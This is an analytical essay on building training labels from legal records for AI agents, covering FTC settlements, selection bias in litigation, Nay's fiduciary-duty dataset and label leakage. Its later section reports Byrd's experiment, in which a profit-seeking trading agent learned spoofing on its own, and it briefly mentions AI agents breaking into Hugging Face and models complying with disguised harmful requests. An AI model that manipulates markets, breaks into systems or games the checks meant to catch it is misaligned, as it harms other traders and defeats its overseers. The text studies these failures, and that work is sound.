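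*FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC “Common Law” of Data Security*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, makes the objection more general. It argues that because the FTC's procedure differs so much from ordinary litigation, the resulting law probably differs in content from what courts would have produced. On this view, a collection of settlements could be consistent with one another and still be wrong about the statute.

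The disagreement matters less if the developer only wants to predict what the FTC will pursue. Settlements are direct evidence of that, and a cautious business may want an agent that avoids anything the FTC has challenged. If the developer wants to teach what the statute prohibits, settlements are evidence of the opinion of one party, the FTC. David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, gave Solove and Hartzog some reason to trust that opinion when he said that staff "wouldn't bring a close case to the Commission". If he is right, most settlements concern conduct that a court would also condemn, so they give a learner fairly reliable examples of clear violations but very little information about where the prohibition's limits are.

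### Fair notice in the Wyndham case

In FTC v. Wyndham (2015), a federal appeals court considered what a business can learn from these records. Hackers had broken into the hotel company's computers three times in 2008 and 2009, and the FTC sued the company for unfair practices. Wyndham asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing, among other things, that it lacked fair notice of which security measures the law required.

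Wyndham had also insisted that the FTC had never issued an interpretation of the statute that deserved a court's deference. The judges accepted this, but reasoned that if courts were to interpret the statute for themselves, Wyndham was entitled to notice only of what the statute meant, not to "ascertainable certainty" about the agency's views. Because this was a civil law regulating business, it was enough that the company could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair. The judges thought this should have been painfully clear to Wyndham after the second break-in.

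The judges found the consent orders in the settlements of little use to anyone trying to work out the law's specific requirements, because the orders admitted no liability and concerned future conduct. They found the accompanying complaints more helpful. They compared the FTC's 2006 complaint against CardSystems, a payment processor, with the one against Wyndham and found that the two matched in five respects. For example, the FTC had accused CardSystems of storing card data in a vulnerable form and failing to use strong passwords, and it accused Wyndham of storing card data in readable text and leaving factory-set passwords in place.

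Wyndham objected that such complaints list several failings that are unlawful "taken together", without specifying which of them matter. The objection did not help the company, because its own alleged failings matched the whole list. But the omission would be a serious problem for a learner, which could not tell from one "unlawful" label on five failings whether three would have been enough, or whether a good password policy would have made up for the lack of a firewall. The learner would need other cases that share some of the failings but have different outcomes, and complaints alone cannot supply the lawful ones.

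Solove, writing on the blog TeachPrivacy, saw the ruling as reaching a conclusion similar to his own, but the judges did not go as far. They held that a complaint can warn a company that it might be liable, which is different from treating the complaint as a statement of the law. They did not decide whether Wyndham's security had been unfair, and the company settled later that year. A developer would therefore be wrong to cite the appeals court as authority for labelling Wyndham's conduct "unlawful".

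### The Rytr order and its reversal

Vladeck's assurance about close cases does not fit every settlement. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that could draft 43 kinds of text, including customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving users the means to deceive consumers, and of unfairly offering a service that could produce endless reviews without regard to accuracy. According to the complaint, 24 subscribers each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews. The FTC did not allege that anyone had posted any of them. Rytr agreed never to offer a review-writing service again, and the commission approved the final order in December.

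Two of the five commissioners dissented. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) argues that the majority's reasoning would also condemn the makers of pencils, paper and printers, which people can use to write false reviews. Ferguson compared Rytr's tool to the video recorder, whose sale the Supreme Court refused to treat as a copyright violation in 1984 because the recorder had substantial lawful uses. In his view, selling such a product breaks the law only if the seller knows or has reason to know that the customer will use it to deceive. As an example, he cited a clockmaker that had licensed its famous trademark to another firm. The licence was innocent in itself, but the clockmaker knew the firm was using the name to mislead buyers and did nothing to stop it.

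Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, thought the majority had ignored the tool's benefits to honest reviewers who wanted help with a first draft. She also objected to using settlements for claims that a court would be very unlikely to accept. She wrote that other companies follow these settlements and may change what they do for fear of being next. An agent trained on the order would also change its behavior, and it could not tell that the legal theory behind the order was weak unless its training data also included the dissents.

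The order lasted about a year. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported its end on 22 December 2025. By then there was a new president and Ferguson chaired the commission, which voted 2-0 to set the order aside. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners found that the facts in the complaint, even if true, did not add up to a violation. They also gave a political reason, finding that the order held back innovation, contrary to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Under that plan, the agency had to review all its past orders for burdens on AI, and according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the first one it had acted on.

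Rytr consented to both the original order and its reversal, so nobody argued the other side and no court ever ruled. Someone compiling training data would have marked the company's conduct "unlawful" in early 2025 and might mark it "lawful" today, although the statute and the conduct are the same. A more accurate record would treat the case as unsettled and store both of the agency's positions with their dates.

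### Which disputes reach judgment

A developer could avoid these difficulties by using only judgments, but the disputes that parties take to court are not a random sample. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) sets out the best-known model of this selection, and *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) restates it along with four decades of criticism and evidence.

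The model places each dispute at a point *y* on a line, according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short of what the law requires. The legal standard is another point, *y\**, and the plaintiff wins at trial if *y* is at or beyond it. Both sides know *y\**, but each estimates *y* with a random error. From these estimates they work out the plaintiff's chance of winning, which the plaintiff puts at *p* and the defendant at *d*. If *J* is the sum in dispute, *C* the two sides' combined cost of a trial and *S* their combined cost of settling, they go to trial when

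*p* − *d* > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

A case goes to trial only if the plaintiff is more optimistic than the defendant by enough to outweigh the savings from settling. Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides $20,000 more than a settlement. Their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning must then differ by more than 20 percentage points. Suppose also that the defendant's estimate of *y* is one standard deviation lower than the plaintiff's. If the plaintiff's estimate of *y* is exactly at the legal standard, the plaintiff sees a 50% chance of winning and the defendant sees a 16% chance. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. If the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations below the standard, the two probabilities are about 2% and 0.1%, so they settle. They disagree about the facts by the same amount in both examples, but the disagreement leads to a trial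 only when the case is close.

Trials therefore cluster around the legal standard. As both sides get better at estimating *y*, the cases that still go to trial lie so close to the standard that about half fall on each side, and plaintiffs win about 50% of them whatever the law is. This prediction, the model's most famous, requires that both sides have the same amount at stake, that neither is systematically better informed, and that they settle whenever a settlement would benefit both. The assumption that everyone knows *y\** may matter little, even for an open-textured standard, where the parties often dispute the position of the line. Only the distance between *y* and *y\** affects the estimates, and errors about either would have a similar effect.

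Later economists mostly disputed the assumption about information. A company usually knows more than the plaintiff about what it did. If the plaintiff makes a single offer, companies that expect to lose will accept it, so those that go to trial will have stronger cases than average. Plaintiffs will then win less often at trial than they would if every dispute were tried. Keith Hylton found that the better-informed side tends to win, and Steven Shavell proved that any win rate is possible. Gelbach (2016) extended Shavell's result to models in which both sides hold the same, highly accurate beliefs.

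Priest and Klein also overestimated how close real courts were to their limiting case. Only about 1% of American cases went to trial, so they inferred that the other 99% settled. But judges end many cases by ruling on motions, and Klerman and Lee put the US settlement rate at about two-thirds. Klerman and Lee conclude that the 50% prediction has only modest support, but that the more basic claim that tried cases are not a random sample holds in nearly every model and most of the data.

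The evidence for that claim is mixed. In a study of medical malpractice, experts reviewed the files of both settled and tried claims. They found that 10% of the claims involving a medical error had gone to trial, compared with 23% of those without one, so the trials over-represented blameless doctors. In thirteenth-century England, judges for a time took jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had already settled. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the cases that had not settled and 37% in those that had, so the contested cases over-represented the guilty. A third study, of contingent-fee cases in New York City, found hardly any difference between settlements and the amounts expected at trial. A developer therefore can't correct for selection with one standard adjustment, and would need evidence from the particular field of law.

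Combining judgments with settlements does not remove the skew either. If Vladeck and the Priest-Klein model are both roughly right, an agency's settlements involve clear violations and trials involve doubtful cases. Neither source contains much clearly lawful conduct, which is most of what an agent will be asked to do.

### What agencies pursue and what nobody detects

Conduct leads to a settlement or judgment only if somebody notices it and decides to act. When Solove and Hartzog wrote, the FTC's privacy division had about 45 staff for the whole country, and the agency often relied on consumers' complaints and press reports to learn of possible violations. Misconduct that annoys customers is therefore more likely to appear in settlements and judgments than misconduct they never find out about.

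Priorities also change with politics and events. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that in 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children, and that Congress then cut back its powers. When it set aside the Rytr order, the FTC announced that it would concentrate on fraud and tangible harm to consumers. A settlement the FTC (2026) completed in August fits that description. Cox Media Group and two other firms agreed to pay $930,000 over allegations that they had deceived customers about an AI-powered "active listening" marketing service. The emphasis moved again after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC* (October 2026), describes reports that the FTC had begun investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR, with a focus on how companies control their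 agents. Such an investigation could produce a series of new records about AI agents without any change in the statute.

A short formula separates the effect of the law from that of enforcement. Let *x* be a description of some conduct. If every record concerns a real violation, then

P(recorded | *x*) = P(violation | *x*) × P(recorded | violation, *x*)

The left side is the probability that conduct of this kind ends up in an enforcement record, and a learner can estimate it from data. The developer wants to know the first factor on the right, the probability that the conduct is unlawful. The second factor is the probability that an authority detects, pursues and publishes a violation of this kind. If authorities sometimes record lawful conduct by mistake, as the FTC now believes it did with Rytr, the right side needs a further term: P(no violation | *x*) × P(recorded | no violation, *x*).

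Suppose a company sells a health product through 1,000 public advertisements and 1,000 private phone calls, and 50 of each contain an unlawful false claim. Anyone can keep a copy of an advertisement, so authorities record 30 of the 50 unlawful advertisements but only 3 of the 50 unlawful calls. From these records, a learner would conclude that advertisements are ten times as likely as calls to be unlawful, although the true rate is 5% for both.

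If the developer marks everything without a record as lawful, 20 of the false advertisements and 47 of the false calls will be mislabeled. An agent trained on this data would learn which false claims get caught, so it might be careful in writing but careless on the phone. If it also had sales targets, it would have a reason to move its false claims to the phone, where the training data had hardly ever marked them as wrong.

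### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Machine-learning methods for learning from positive and unlabelled examples are designed for data of this sort. The positive examples here are the recorded violations. The methods treat all other conduct as unlabelled, a mixture of lawful conduct and unrecorded violations, instead of assuming it is lawful.

The simplest version trains a model to tell recorded conduct from unrecorded conduct, so that its score for *x* estimates P(recorded | *x*). It then assumes that every violation has the same chance, *c*, of entering the record, an assumption called "selected completely at random". The formula above then becomes P(recorded | *x*) = *c* × P(violation | *x*), so dividing the score by *c* gives an estimate of the probability of a violation. A developer who does not know *c* can still use the scores to rank conduct by how likely it is to be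 a violation, because dividing every score by the same number does not change their order.

To estimate *c*, the developer can average the model's scores on clear violations that it did not see in training. The probability of a violation in these cases is 1, so the model's score should equal *c*. Open-textured standards have such clear cases, but agencies may be much more likely to pursue them than doubtful ones. Suppose agencies record 60% of clear violations and 10% of those near the line. If conduct near the line has an even chance of being unlawful, the model's score will be 5%. Dividing by 0.6 gives about 8%, but the right answer is 50%. The correction would leave the agent far too confident that doubtful conduct is lawful, when it ought to hesitate.

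It fails for the health company too. Across both kinds of sales pitch, authorities recorded 33 of the 100 violations, so *c* is 0.33. Dividing the recorded rates of 3% and 0.3% by *c* gives estimates of about 9% for advertisements and 0.9% for calls, which are still tenfold apart. With a separate recording rate for each, the developer would divide 3% by 0.6 and 0.3% by 0.06 and get the correct 5% both times.

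A learner cannot work out those separate rates from the records alone. A recorded rate of 3% would result if 5% of the advertisements were unlawful and authorities recorded 60% of the violations, but also if 30% were unlawful and they recorded 10%. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases. Somebody has to examine conduct chosen at random, whether or not anyone has complained about it. A lawyer who listened to 400 of the calls and read 400 of the advertisements would expect to find about 20 false claims in each set, and the apparent difference between calls and advertisements would disappear.

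Random checks of this kind are easier in trading, where an auditor can sample from an exchange's log of every order, than in negotiation or sales, where nobody records every conversation. If a developer finds a pool of unlabelled conduct, its descriptions have to resemble those in the enforcement records. Otherwise the model may learn to recognise how government lawyers write instead of the conduct they describe.

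## Can court opinions and enforcement cases be turned into labelled examples?

In a January 2023 study, Nay tried to turn court opinions into labelled examples on a large scale. The study concerns fiduciary duty, an open-textured standard that requires people such as company directors, investment advisers and trustees to act in the interests of those they serve. Nay hoped such examples would eventually help train agents, but the study only tests whether language models can predict what a court thought of someone's conduct.

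### From 18,000 opinions to 500

Fastcase, a legal data company, supplied the text of more than 18,000 opinions that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, issued by US federal district courts and state courts between January 2018 and December 2022. Nay kept the 1,000 that discussed the subject most extensively and used text-davinci-003, then OpenAI's newest language model, to rewrite them as a series of time steps.

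Each time step has three parts. The state describes the relevant circumstances, the action is what the alleged fiduciary did, and the "legal reward" is the court's view of that action, which can be positive, negative or unsure. The opinions were too long for the model to read at once, so Nay's software fed them in piece by piece and kept a short memory of the story between pieces. Nay instructed the model to leave out material unrelated to the facts, such as discussions of other cases. The model then reviewed its own output, and Nay discarded the opinions where the model was not confident that the result described real fiduciary obligations. Just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps each, which suggests a total of roughly 3,500 steps.

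In the test, each model had to predict the legal reward from the state and the action. Text-davinci-003 was right 78% of the time. Its predecessor, text-davinci-002, scored 73%, and curie, a smaller model from 2020, scored 27%. The labels were about evenly split between positive and negative, so a program that always gave the same answer would have scored about 50%.

Curie's low score could come from guessing or answering "unsure" rather than from consistently getting the law backwards. The models could answer "positive", "negative" or "unsure", but every step that counted towards the score was labelled positive or negative. Choosing among the three answers at random would therefore score about 33%, and a model that often answered "unsure" would do worse. Curie also gave no confidence ratings when asked for them, so it may have struggled with the format.

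The two newer models did rate their confidence, from 0 to 100. When text-davinci-003's rating was above 50, its accuracy rose only three points, to 81%. An agent that used this rating to decide when to consult a lawyer would still have been wrong on nearly a fifth of the steps it rated above 50.

All three models are long obsolete, so their scores don't show what current systems can do. Nay expected accuracy to keep rising as models improved, but a direct replication with newer ones is hard to find. *CHANCERY* (2025) comes fairly close. It tests whether models can tell if a proposed action by a company's executives, board or shareholders is consistent with the company's charter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.5% and GPT-4o 75.2%, while the best agent built on a language model reached 78.1%. The last figure almost equals Nay's, but the tests are too different to compare, because *CHANCERY* gives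 the model the charter to read, whereas most of the content of fiduciary duty is spread over thousands of decisions.

### A model that marked its own work

The highest-scoring model had also written the labels. Nay defended this by citing research in which people agreed with 90–100% of a language model's labels, and argued that a model working from the text of a court opinion has an even firmer basis for its labels.

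Even if that is right, a small error rate could matter a great deal. Suppose 10% of the labels were wrong. If the model's mistakes in the test had nothing to do with its mistakes in labelling, its measured accuracy *m* would depend on its true accuracy *a* as follows:

*m* = 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*)

The first term covers correct predictions that match correct labels, and the second covers wrong predictions that match wrong labels. With *m* at 78%, *a* is 85%, so the test would have underrated the model. But if the model repeated all its labelling mistakes in its predictions, 10 of the 78 points would be shared errors and its true accuracy would be 68%. This is a serious possibility, because a model that mistakes an accusation for a finding when labelling may well do the same when predicting. The lead of text-davinci-003 over its predecessor could also come partly from its predictions matching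 labels it wrote itself.

When the study appeared, a team of paralegals was still checking the labels, so it was not yet known how many were wrong. Nay described the results as provisional and promised a larger, corrected dataset. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of 162 tests of legal reasoning to which Nay also contributed, used a slower method in which legal professionals designed the tasks by hand.

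Nay also excluded the steps labelled "unsure" from the scoring, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can identify unsettled cases, where an agent most needs to hesitate. The self-review may have removed more of these cases, if the opinions that were hard for the model to summarise were also the ones in which the law was unclear.

### The M&T Bank example

Nay prints the labels in full for one case, which concerns a retirement plan for M&T Bank employees. Text-davinci-003 marked one of the case's six steps "unsure" and the other five "negative" for the bank. *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law* (2024) later reprinted the example to illustrate the method.

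Nay's example is very likely based on Chief Judge Frank Geraci's ruling in a suit by M&T Bank workers. They sued in May 2016, complaining that their 401(k) plan offered too many of the bank's own expensive funds. Several phrases in the example match, almost word for word, the allegations in PLANSPONSOR's *Judge Moves Forward Some Claims in M&T Bank Proprietary Funds Suit*, a trade-press report of the ruling. Castro-Pagan's *M&T Bank Workers Advance Suit Over In-House 401(k) Investments* dates the order to 11 September 2018, within the period Nay covered.

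The ruling was on a motion to dismiss, as in the D-Link case, so Geraci had heard no evidence about what the bank or anyone else had done. The table compares the labels with the ruling as PLANSPONSOR describes it.

| Step | Conduct | Nay's label | What the judge decided | Better label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bank appointed or removed members of the committee that ran the plan | Unsure | This did not make the bank a fiduciary | No breach by the bank, which owed no fiduciary duty on these facts |
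| 2 | The bank added six funds from Wilmington Trust, a company it had bought | Negative | It was too early to say that the workers had sued too late | Undecided |
| 3 | The bank left members in costlier versions of the same funds | Negative | The claim could continue, and the reasons for the choice were a matter for later | Possible breach by the committee, if the allegations are true |
| 4 | The bank and its board did not review the trustees' performance often enough | Negative | It was too early to define the duty to monitor | Undecided |
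| 5 | The bank offered its own mutual funds instead of cheaper collective trusts | Negative | The claim could continue, and the factual disputes were "for another day" | Possible breach by the committee, if the allegations are true |
| 6 | The bank did not monitor the plan's investments | Negative | It was too early to define the duty to monitor | Undecided |

The judge reached a firm conclusion on only one of the six steps, in the bank's favour. The model marked that step "unsure", so Nay's scoring would have left it out. The other five would have counted, and a model would have received full marks for condemning the bank for things no court had found it did. The labels also name the wrong defendant, since Geraci dismissed the bank from the suit and the claims went forward against the committee.

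On the third step, the defendants argued that the more expensive shares had advantages, such as being easier to sell. Judge Geraci replied that the evidence might show that the defendants had prudent reasons, or that the two kinds of share were not really identical, but that he could not yet tell.

No court ever ruled on the merits of the suit. Law360's *In re*, a timeline of the case, shows no such ruling between a request to treat it as a class action in March 2019 and preliminary approval of a settlement in April 2020. The settlement was $20.85 million, according to PLANSPONSOR, and Bloomberg Law records its final approval on 3 September 2020. Defendants sometimes settle claims they might have won, so a developer can't treat a payment of that size as confirmation of the "negative" labels.

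Reading the opinion in pieces may explain the mistake. A judge usually says near the start of such an opinion that the court is taking the complaint's allegations as true. A model that reads page 20 without page 2 could easily mistake "the plan failed to use its bargaining power" for the judge's own conclusion. Current models can read a whole opinion at once, which should help, but they would still need instructions to record who made each claim. One example can't show how common the error is in the other 500 opinions, but it is unlikely to be rare, because so much American civil litigation ends after a ruling on a motion.

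### Facts written by someone who knows the outcome

Even if the labels were corrected, the wording of the descriptions could give them away. In the sixth step, the state is that the plaintiffs accuse the fiduciaries of failing to monitor the investments, and the action is that the bank failed to monitor them. A model could predict "negative" from this wording without knowing anything about fiduciary duty, because "failed" already implies that the bank should have monitored the investments.

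Opinions after a full trial have a subtler version of the same flaw. Suppose an adviser moved a widow's savings into a fund that paid the adviser a commission. A judge who found a breach might write that the adviser steered her into the fund without looking at cheaper ones. A judge who found no breach might write that she asked for a steady income and that the adviser told her about the commission. Both accounts could be true. Each judge has selected the facts that support the result, as a good opinion should, and a model can learn to predict the result from that selection.

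In machine learning, leakage is information about the answer that gets into the question. Here it could be called hindsight leakage, because the person who described the conduct already knew how the case would end. An agent about to move somebody's savings has no such description, only account statements, fund prices and perhaps an email from the client.

*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) summarises a 2023 review by Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride of 171 papers on predicting court decisions. Only 12 of the papers, or 7%, really predicted decisions. Most of the others suffered from leakage, because they used the text of the final judgment, which contains the verdict. The few genuine attempts were much less accurate. Deleting the verdict removes the most obvious leak, but Medvedeva and McBride also object to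 using the judge's account of the facts, because it too was written by someone who knew the verdict.

One remedy is to use documents that existed before the decision. Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022) did this for American class actions in *ClassActionPrediction*, giving models the plaintiffs' complaints instead of the court's summary of the facts. Human experts predicted 53% of the outcomes correctly, and their best model predicted 63%. These figures suggest how hard the problem becomes without the judge's narrative, though they are not directly comparable with Nay's 78%, because predicting who will win a lawsuit is a different task from predicting what a judge thought of one action.

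A complaint is also written with hindsight, though, because its writer knows that something went wrong, even before there is a verdict. The M&T workers alleged that the Wilmington funds had cost them tens of millions of dollars. Nobody choosing funds in 2011 could have known how they would perform in later years. But the workers also alleged that an impartial review would have shown how badly the funds had already done, which a committee could have looked up. An example for training an agent should include the funds' record up to the date of the decision and leave out later losses.

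A model can also know the answer because it saw the case in training. Nay argued that the models could not have memorised the test answers because the dataset was not on the internet. The structured labels were not online, but court opinions are public records, and the trade press had covered the M&T ruling more than four years earlier. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which could solve most problems on a programming contest's website from before its training data ended in September 2021, but could not solve later ones. A tester can reduce this risk by using only opinions issued after a model's training data ends, as long as the events were not already in the news.

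### Labels from other records

Some legal records already contain labels, so nobody has to extract them from a judge's reasoning. Peter Henderson and colleagues used one such label in *Pile of Law* (2022), a 256-gigabyte collection of legal text. Decisions in US immigration cases identify some people by name and others by a pseudonym, such as their initials. The researchers hid the names and trained a model to predict from the surrounding text whether the decision had used a real name or a pseudonym.

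A program can collect such labels reliably because the decision-maker's choice is visible on the page. The model learns when officials thought a person's identity needed protection, which depends on context in ways that would be hard to write down as a rule. But an official's choice of initials in one case does not mean that using the full name would have been unlawful. The method teaches a custom, and it works only where officials regularly do what the agent must learn to do. It would not work for an agent that trades wheat, for example, because judges don't place such orders.

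For spoofing, a developer can take the label from an enforcement case and the description from the exchange's log. Hindsight doesn't affect the log, because a machine recorded each order as it arrived, before anyone suspected the trader. Do and Putniņš (2023) used prosecuted cases this way to build a detector. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) mentions another group that obtained data from Chinese regulators after publicised enforcement actions and could identify the days when spoofing occurred.

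A label for a whole day is coarse because a spoofer also places genuine orders, and Coscia's scheme depended on them. The logs lack the evidence about purpose that decided his case. The detector also learns only the kinds of spoofing that authorities have caught.

Researchers have tried to avoid this dependence by making examples themselves. One team inserted artificial spoofing sequences into historical data for four stocks and trained standard classifiers to find them. The labels are certain because the researchers know which orders they added. But spoofing works by making other traders react, and *Learning Not to Spoof* points out that the traders in a historical log cannot react to an inserted order. The paper therefore simulates the entire market, though the simulation's realism depends on how closely its simulated traders behave like real ones.

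*Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2024) uses weak supervision, which means training on many easy-to-produce but imperfect labels instead of a few reliable ones. A detector trained this way could detect forms of spoofing that no regulator has prosecuted. But the labels usually come from somebody's idea of what spoofing looks like, such as an unusually large order that the trader soon cancels. The detector could therefore be very good at finding that pattern without determining whether it is illegal.

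For *FINSAFETYBENCH*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used criminal judgments to write requests that an AI model ought to refuse. They collected Chinese judgments on 11 kinds of financial crime, including market manipulation and insider trading, and added ethics practice questions from a professional exam for investment analysts. One language model summarised each judgment as a pattern of criminal behaviour, and a second turned the summaries and exam questions into requests from an imaginary user. The researchers kept only the requests that a third model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, consistently refused. This left 1,201 requests, and they added 680 from existing datasets. Graduate students in finance checked the material at several stages, which had not yet been done in Nay's study.

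Hou and colleagues tested six models and found that the general-purpose ones refused almost all of the plain requests but often complied with disguised ones. The high refusal rate on plain requests is partly a result of the method, because the researchers had already removed every request that one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, failed to refuse. The discarded requests probably included the most instructive ones, in which the crime was hard to recognise.

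In one published example from the dataset, a portfolio manager wants to keep risky shares in clients' accounts "without fully disclosing these additional risk factors". Those words make the request easy to refuse. An agent managing the accounts itself would have to notice, without being told, that the clients had asked for moderate risk and that nobody had warned them about the shares. The dataset contains only harmful requests, so it cannot show whether a model over-complies by refusing lawful ones.

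### What a label should record

Each of these datasets reduces a legal source to a short text and a one-word verdict, and the M&T example went wrong because that format had no place for the fact that a judge was discussing an accusation. A better format would keep the details that determine how far anyone can rely on the verdict. For the third M&T step, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
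|---|---|
| Source | A federal trial judge's ruling, which does not bind other courts |
| Procedural stage | Motion to dismiss; the judge treated the allegations as true |
| Date | Ruling in September 2018; final approval of a settlement in September 2020, with no decision on the merits |
| Jurisdiction | United States, under the federal statute on employee retirement plans |
| Facts knowable at the time | The plan had over a billion dollars in assets; cheaper shares were allegedly available in funds with the same investments and manager |
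| Facts to leave out | Members' later losses; the lawsuit; the words "failed to" |
| Still in dispute | Whether the costlier shares had advantages, such as being easier to sell |
| Label | Possible breach by the committee if the allegations are true; no finding |

The jurisdiction matters even when all the cases come from one country and use the same legal term. Nay's opinions came from federal and state courts and could involve company directors as well as trustees of retirement plans. American courts generally give directors much more leeway than trustees for decisions that turn out badly. Without this field, two similar decisions with opposite labels could make the law look inconsistent, when the two people owed different duties. The date lets a developer find and change labels after a higher court overrules a decision, as would have been necessary after the UK Supreme Court's ruling in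 Waller-Edwards.

The dispute over liquidity could supply two further examples. In one, the committee compares the two kinds of share and chooses the more expensive one because members may need to withdraw money quickly. In the other, it never looks at the alternatives. Geraci's remarks suggest that the first would be easier to defend, but he did not decide either, so a lawyer would have to label both and mark the labels as predictions.

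Filling in these fields would probably take less time than the scale of Nay's project suggests. If a paralegal spent half an hour on each of the 500 opinions, the work would take 250 hours, or about six weeks full-time. A current language model could draft the entries, as long as the developer then tested a different model. The paralegal would mostly check who said what, and at which stage of the case.

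## How can an agent be trained to avoid conduct defined only by examples?

A developer who has labelled cases can use them to teach an agent in two main ways. One is to train a recogniser on the examples and use its score to lower the agent's reward or change its choices. The other, which works only for agents built on language models, is to train the model on the cases or on written principles and rely on it to apply what it has learned. With either method, the agent may learn something that fits the examples but differs from the prohibition.

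### A trading agent that discovers spoofing

In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) used reinforcement learning to model what encourages traders to spoof, hoping to help regulators. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, David Byrd investigated whether a developer who only wants a profitable trading agent could accidentally train one that spoofs, and whether examples of spoofing could prevent this.

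The experiment simulates a stock market. Five hundred traders place orders at random around a private estimate of the stock's value, and another 500 trade whenever the price differs from their own estimate. Ten high-frequency traders try to predict short-term price moves from the order book, the list of waiting orders. Spoofing hurts these ten most because fake orders mislead traders who rely on the book.

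Public market data does not show which orders came from the same trader, so Byrd hand-coded a script to produce examples of spoofing. The script buys shares at a fair price and then places bids slightly below the best bid. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise the price. The script keeps its bids close to the market without letting them fill, sells its shares, and cancels the bids. It also has an "honest" mode that leaves out the fake bids. Byrd ran 1,160 simulated trading days, recorded every order and cancellation, and cut each trader's record into sequences of 20 actions. Byrd labeled 84,666 of the 2,611,707 sequences (3.2%) "spoofing" because they came from the script in its spoofing mode.

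The recogniser is a neural network that takes one sequence and produces a score, Θ, between 0 and 1. On roughly 520,000 unseen sequences, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing. This result is nearly perfect, but the task was much easier than recognising spoofing in general. Every positive example came from the same script, so the network could succeed by learning that script's patterns. It also needed only two facts about each action: whether it was an order or a cancellation, and whether it was on the buying or the selling side. Byrd left out prices and quantities because they did not improve the result. The recogniser therefore cannot detect the difference between large and small orders, which was important evidence against Coscia.

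Byrd then replaced the script with a Q-learning agent, which learns by a form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. The state is a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent owns shares and whether it has unfilled orders. The agent can buy at once, bid slightly below the market, sell, cancel its open orders, replace a bid with a new one, or do nothing. Each of these actions is lawful by itself. The reward is the profit or loss when the agent sells, minus a small charge for each message to the exchange.

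Nothing in this design refers to spoofing. But after ten simulated days of training, the agent's trading had an average recogniser score of 0.755, and for most order sizes it made more money than the scripted spoofer. Byrd also tested a restricted version that could only buy, sell or do nothing. It could not spoof because it could not place waiting bids or cancel them, and it made less than 1% as much as the unrestricted agent.

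### Reward shaping and reranking

Byrd tried two ways of using the recogniser to guide the agent. Reward shaping changes the reward. When the agent sells at a profit *r*, it receives

*r′* = *r*(1 − Θ)

where Θ is the score of its last 20 visible actions. A profit of $1,000 counts as $950 if the score is 0.05, and as $100 if the score is 0.9. The agent's estimates for actions that lead to high scores gradually fall, and it chooses them less often.

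Reranking leaves the reward alone and changes the choice. The unguided agent picks actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(*Q*), so it usually but not always takes the one with the highest estimate. With reranking, the program adds each possible action to the recent history, runs the recogniser on the result, and multiplies *Q* by 1 − Θ before the agent chooses:

*P*(*a* | *s*) = exp[*Q*(*s*, *a*)(1 − Θ*ₐ*)] / Σ*ⱼ* exp[*Q*(*s*, *j*)(1 − Θ*ⱼ*)]

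Suppose the agent can cancel its bids, with an estimate of 3, or do nothing, with an estimate of 1. Without reranking, it cancels 88% of the time. If cancelling would complete a sequence that scores 0.9 and doing nothing would score 0, the estimate for cancelling drops to 0.3 and its probability to 33%. Reranking discourages the suspicious action without ruling it out. But when an estimate is negative, multiplying it by a small number brings it closer to zero, so a high score makes a loss-making action more likely.

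Shaping has a related weakness, because an agent that keeps a fraction of its profit may still find a violation worthwhile if the profit is large enough. For comparison, Byrd wrote two fixed strategies, an honest one that made $517 a day and a spoofing one that made $48,627 a day with an average score of 0.842. Taking 84.2% off the spoofing profit leaves about $7,700, nearly 15 times what honest trading earned. The score would have to reach about 0.99 for honest trading to earn more. These figures are averages, and the score at the moment of each sale may have been higher, which could explain why shaping worked as well as it did.

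### Scores, profits and the losses of other traders

The table gives the average result for each agent. The last column shows how the high-frequency traders fared in the same market.

| Agent | Recogniser score | Daily profit | Result for high-frequency traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fixed strategy | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Spoofing fixed strategy | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
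| Unconstrained learner | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |
| Learner with reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |

Both kinds of guidance lowered the score by at least 90%. The guided agent made about a third of the unconstrained learner's profit, but still around forty times as much as the honest strategy. The comparison with the unconstrained learner is rough because its profit of $61,764 comes from its largest order size, while its score is an average over six sizes. At one smaller size, it made $120,997. Guidance also removed that learner's rare but enormous losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when someone accidentally traded against its fake bids.

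Byrd concludes that the guided agents made respectable profits without learning to spoof. The experiment can't establish that they didn't learn to spoof, because the recogniser that guided the training also judged the result. Byrd openly stipulates that a high score counts as spoofing in this work. A mean score of 0.043 is also ambiguous, since it could come from sequences that all looked very slightly suspicious or from 4% that looked exactly like spoofing.

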